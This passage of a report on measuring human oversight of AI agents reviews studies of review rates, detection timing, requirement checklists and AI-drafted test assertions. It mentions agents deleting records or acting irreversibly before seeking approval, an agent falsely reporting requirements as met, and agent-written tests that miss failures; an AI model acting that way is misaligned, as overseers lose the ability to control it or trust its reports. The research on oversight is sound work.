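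The effect occurred mainly in three open-weight models, while the two Anthropic models barely changed. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the false alarms. The errors in this experiment were easy to find, so it doesn't show whether a detailed account would make a reviewer more likely to miss a hidden error.

The right number of rejections also depends on the agent. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who are about as accurate as the AI do best with no general tendency to accept or reject its advice. When the AI is more accurate than they are, they do better if they lean towards accepting. An overseer should therefore override a poor agent much more often than an excellent one.

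Two agents that are about equally accurate can need different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Two of the systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. An overseer of the first system would have to review about a third more cases, regardless of how diligent the overseer was.

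### Timing, quality and final results

Overseers may catch a fault too late to prevent the harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, the time and mental effort interventions take, and how well things recover afterwards. If an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the request notifies the overseer but gives them no control over the action.

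Suppose an agent starts deleting customer records at 10:00. If Ines is overseeing it, she stops it at 10:01 and restores the few records it has deleted. If Karl is overseeing it, he notices at 10:30, when most are gone. Both detect the fault, but Karl's delay allows much more harm. Measuring this in real work requires detailed logs and an expert to judge what a reasonable overseer could have noticed, and when. Simulations are easier to score but less realistic. Rewarding impressive rescues could also encourage overseers to let small problems grow before stepping in, so employers should give at least as much credit for preventing problems.

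Overseers also need a fair chance to intervene. Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it, because a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell when to use it. They add that reviewing every action would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. A low score may therefore reflect poor tools or too little time.

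Another option is to have someone independent judge the final results. Chatrath and colleagues use one set of cases to choose a rule for sending cases to a human, then test that rule on separate cases with known answers. This measures whether the agent and its human reviewers produce reliable work together, which an employer cares about directly.

The overseer's share of the credit is harder to measure. If Ines's agent is right 72% of the time alone and 80% of the time under her supervision, she adds eight points. If Karl raises a weaker agent from 50% to 65%, he adds 15, but he also had more mistakes to correct. Comparing them fairly requires giving them the same agent and the same jobs. Independent judges also cost money and sometimes disagree, and many jobs have no known answer. Overseers who choose the jobs can still improve the final results by choosing easy ones.

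### Whether declaring expectations first helps

A match rate might still be worthwhile if stating an expectation made people better at finding faults. Searches on this topic found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested this by comparing overseers who wrote their own acceptance criteria, or predicted an agent's result, with overseers who did neither.

The closest experiment gave people a list of requirements somebody else had written. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge a web-searching agent's answers. Each person saw some answers with the agent's ordinary record of its work and others with a redesigned record that listed the requirements, showed which ones the agent had apparently met, and stated the agent's assumptions.

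People judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either record. The small gain came from the correct answers, of which they wrongly rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new one.

When people caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the requirements and 271 without them. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the requirements and 3.64 without them. One likely reason is that the list followed the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. An employer who tries something similar should leave the boxes blank until the overseer has checked the evidence.

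Reading someone else's list of criteria may also help an overseer less than writing one, because the writer has to think about what could go wrong. But many overseers now approve criteria drafted by an AI system. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 programmers could judge such drafts. Each draft was an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a program's output breaks a stated rule.

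The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. In signal detection terms, their hit rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate was 26%, so their sensitivity was about 0.6, far below the 2.1 in Ines's example. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made people less accurate and more confident.

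The incorrect assertions in this experiment would sometimes have failed good code, which would lower a match rate, but incomplete assertions raise it. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. A model's draft assertion checked the answer only when the function returned true, so a function that always returned false would have passed every time. The programmers' ratings of completeness correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many planted bugs an assertion could detect. Even a list of checks that looks complete may miss failures. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents failed hidden tests in 45% of the stages where their own tests covered every acceptance criterion.

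Making a judgement before seeing the agent's answer may help. Benk and Miller had 290 people decide whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone, and knowing more about the subject didn't prevent this shift. Those who could explore the evidence with AI support but saw no recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone. They took longer, though, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation, and overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

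Requiring an independent answer first is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such steps with 199 people. They found that the steps can reduce overreliance on AI, but mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text to get past the step. Similarly, an overseer who has to make a prediction before every job could write "the tests will pass" each time, which would be easy to meet but useless.

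The programmers in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) had to solve each problem themselves before they saw the AI's code. In pilot tests without this step, many people copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question. The main experiment had no group that skipped the step, so it didn't measure how much the step helped. An overseer who followed this practice would also have to do work they had delegated partly to avoid doing.

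Even a carefully written expectation can become outdated during a job. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people changed their goals after seeing what the agent found. Some added dishes to a restaurant order once they saw the menu. One person asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided this was "probably good enough". A strict match rate would count that result as a miss, even though the overseer accepted it.
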